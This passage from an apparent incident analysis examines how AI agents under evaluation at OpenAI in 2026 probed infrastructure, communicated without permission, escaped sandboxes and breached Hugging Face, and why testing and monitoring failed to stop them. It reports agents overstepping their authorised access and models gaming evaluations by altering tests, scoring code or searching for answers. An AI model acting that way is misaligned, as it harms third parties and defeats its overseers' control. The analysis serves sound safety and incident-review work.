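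Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and the model's attempts at training tasks, or review the developer's decisions during training. If a developer sees worrying reasoning and trains the model on nicer examples until the reasoning looks better, the training may have removed the tendency or only the evidence of it, and tests of the model can't show which. Reviewing a log of what the developer saw and changed would at least give an assessor reason to be suspicious.

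In late September, after the incident, Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it because it arose much earlier in development. This is almost certainly right for the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it, so an outside evaluator waiting for a release candidate would never have received it.

But Apollo gave a different reason in July. The agents' reasoning was often frank, and one described what they were doing as "arguably unauthorized". They weren't hiding a stable long-term plan behind good behaviour, so the two conditions for escaping a final test don't seem to have applied. A finished version of the research model might well have shown the same behaviour if given impossible tasks, a shared download service and many fellow agents. The incident is good evidence for testing models that a company uses only internally, but weaker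 evidence that training makes failures disappear from view before it ends.

GPT-5.6 Sol also complicates the argument. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested the model and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. This wasn't necessarily a false negative, because Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, and cheating on a benchmark differs from the kind of scheming Apollo was looking for. METR's evaluation, however, found an unusual amount of cheating in the final version of Sol. An evaluation at the end of development can therefore detect a related tendency if the evaluators look for it.

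Test conditions may matter as much as the stage of development. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If, hypothetically, the rate fell from 5% of runs to 0.05%, a team with 100 runs would have a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once under the original conditions, but only a 5% chance with the normal harness and prompt. A red team that tests only the product could therefore easily miss what the same model does in a laboratory.

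OpenAI's later analysis supports Apollo on one point. In a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and training sometimes rewarded them. Severe cases of unauthorised communication also increased. An assessor who looked for these patterns during the run could have warned of the problem before July. AISI has similarly suggested testing whenever a model in training exceeds the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, rather than waiting for its release.

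Earlier access would have helped only if someone had acted on the findings. OpenAI's own team had enough access in May to see an agent communicating and using the internet without permission. An outsider with the same access might have taken this more seriously because they had no training schedule to protect, but they might also have had to persuade the same managers.

### Warnings before the incident

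The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that nobody should have been surprised by the models' hacking ability. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that leading models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them to break into realistic systems. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. If Epoch AI is right, existing tests had already revealed the models' hacking ability, and a wider search for dangerous abilities would have added little.

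Epoch AI separates this from the question of whether a model would choose to carry out such an attack. Being able to do so doesn't normally mean that a model will. But there had also been warnings about the models' behaviour. NIST had collected cases of models cheating in evaluations, including some that METR caught altering the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI, which also evaluates models, had caught some searching the web for benchmark answers and had experimented with blocking their access to Hugging Face. Epoch AI cites an even closer case, in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cyber task. The model tried to get into the evaluation's infrastructure and set off a security alert.

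People inside the industry expected something similar. In a *Fortune* article written a week after the disclosure, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called this an open secret among developers (Toner, 2026). In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an unnamed OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. The employee added that OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default.

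That gap in monitoring is a failure of scope in a broad sense. OpenAI knew that its models could hack and that models cheat on tests, but it gave less protection to an evaluation that combined the two. It apparently treated the model mainly as the subject of the test and gave too little weight to the risk that the model would attack the system running it.

The gap doesn't explain the decisions made in late June and early July, when people already had evidence. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the download service as a message board and to move through the network. OpenAI's technical report records the advice not to stop the run, but its account of that day gives no reason for it. A week later, OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. It repaired the known flaws, told the service's developer about the vulnerability and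 restarted the evaluations. The agents found another way out within a day or so.

The repairs closed particular routes but left the models' behaviour unchanged. A security team normally responds to a break-in by finding and fixing the flaw, which works reasonably well if the intruder then has to start again from outside. Here the intruders were the models, and OpenAI itself put them back inside on 7 July with the same impossible tasks.

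Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, and the timeline supports both claims. The lack of monitoring helps explain why OpenAI didn't notice the attack around 10 July, but not why the evaluation was running that week at all.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day says they should have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, quotes the technical report's wording under a headline that goes further than either account. An earlier response might well have prevented this attack, but a pause alone would not have changed the model. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation for a week,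 fixed the same flaws and started again, the agents might have broken into another company in August.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. The criticism matters because METR had no mandate to investigate those subjects. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether the on-call staff in June had the authority to stop the run, or whether anyone had told them about the events of May.

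Many of OpenAI's remedies concern containment, monitoring and response, which fits the view that the main problem wasn't a lack of red teaming. The company now requires reasoning monitors in every evaluation that lets its most capable models use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule applied to the 27 June alert, the responders could hardly have called it false, because they had already confirmed what the agents were doing.

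### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The warnings look much clearer in a table that ends with a break-in than they would have at the time. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people thought the outcome of a historical episode had been more predictable if they already knew it. The responders on 27 June were looking at suspicious network activity from an evaluation whose purpose was to make models hack things. If such alerts were common and usually harmless, letting the run continue was an understandable mistake.

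This defence is weaker for the decision to resume on 7 July. By then, the agents had taken control of a shared service and knocked it out, which should have seemed serious even to someone who didn't know what would follow. In the GPT-4o case, hindsight makes the testers' vague unease look more important than it probably did at the time, because people who try a new version often find something about it slightly odd.

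Another difficulty is that these cases are famous because testing failed to prevent them. A failure that a developer finds and fixes before release may get a line in a system card or no mention at all. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the problem. Booth explains that California and New York require large developers to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach became public because the victim announced it, and OpenAI then chose to disclose its part.

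Looking only at missed failures can make scope seem more important than it is. Suppose a system has 100 serious failures, of which 80 are not on the testers' list, and the testers find half of each kind. They miss 50 failures, 40 of them unlisted. Anyone who studied only those 50 might blame the list, although it made no difference to the testers' success. Checking the failures they caught would reveal the mistake, because 80% of those were unlisted too. In reality a list probably does make a difference, as the experiment with code reviewers suggests, but a handful of notorious misses can't show how much.

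The developers' explanations also need some caution. A company can say that a risk was not on its list without blaming anyone, and adding it to the next list is usually easy. Admitting that people knew about a problem and carried on is more embarrassing and may have legal consequences. OpenAI's admissions about the GPT-4o release and the early signs of the Hugging Face incident are therefore more credible, since it had little to gain from inventing them. For the same reason, published accounts may understate how often companies fail to act on problems they know about.

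Figures on the failures that testing caught would make it easier to judge both the tests and the people who respond to them. If OpenAI's agents had escaped from sandboxes 50 times before June 2026 and a quick repair had always been enough, the staff who let the evaluation continue were following a routine that had worked. If the agents had escaped only twice, the staff had much less reason to expect the next repair to hold.
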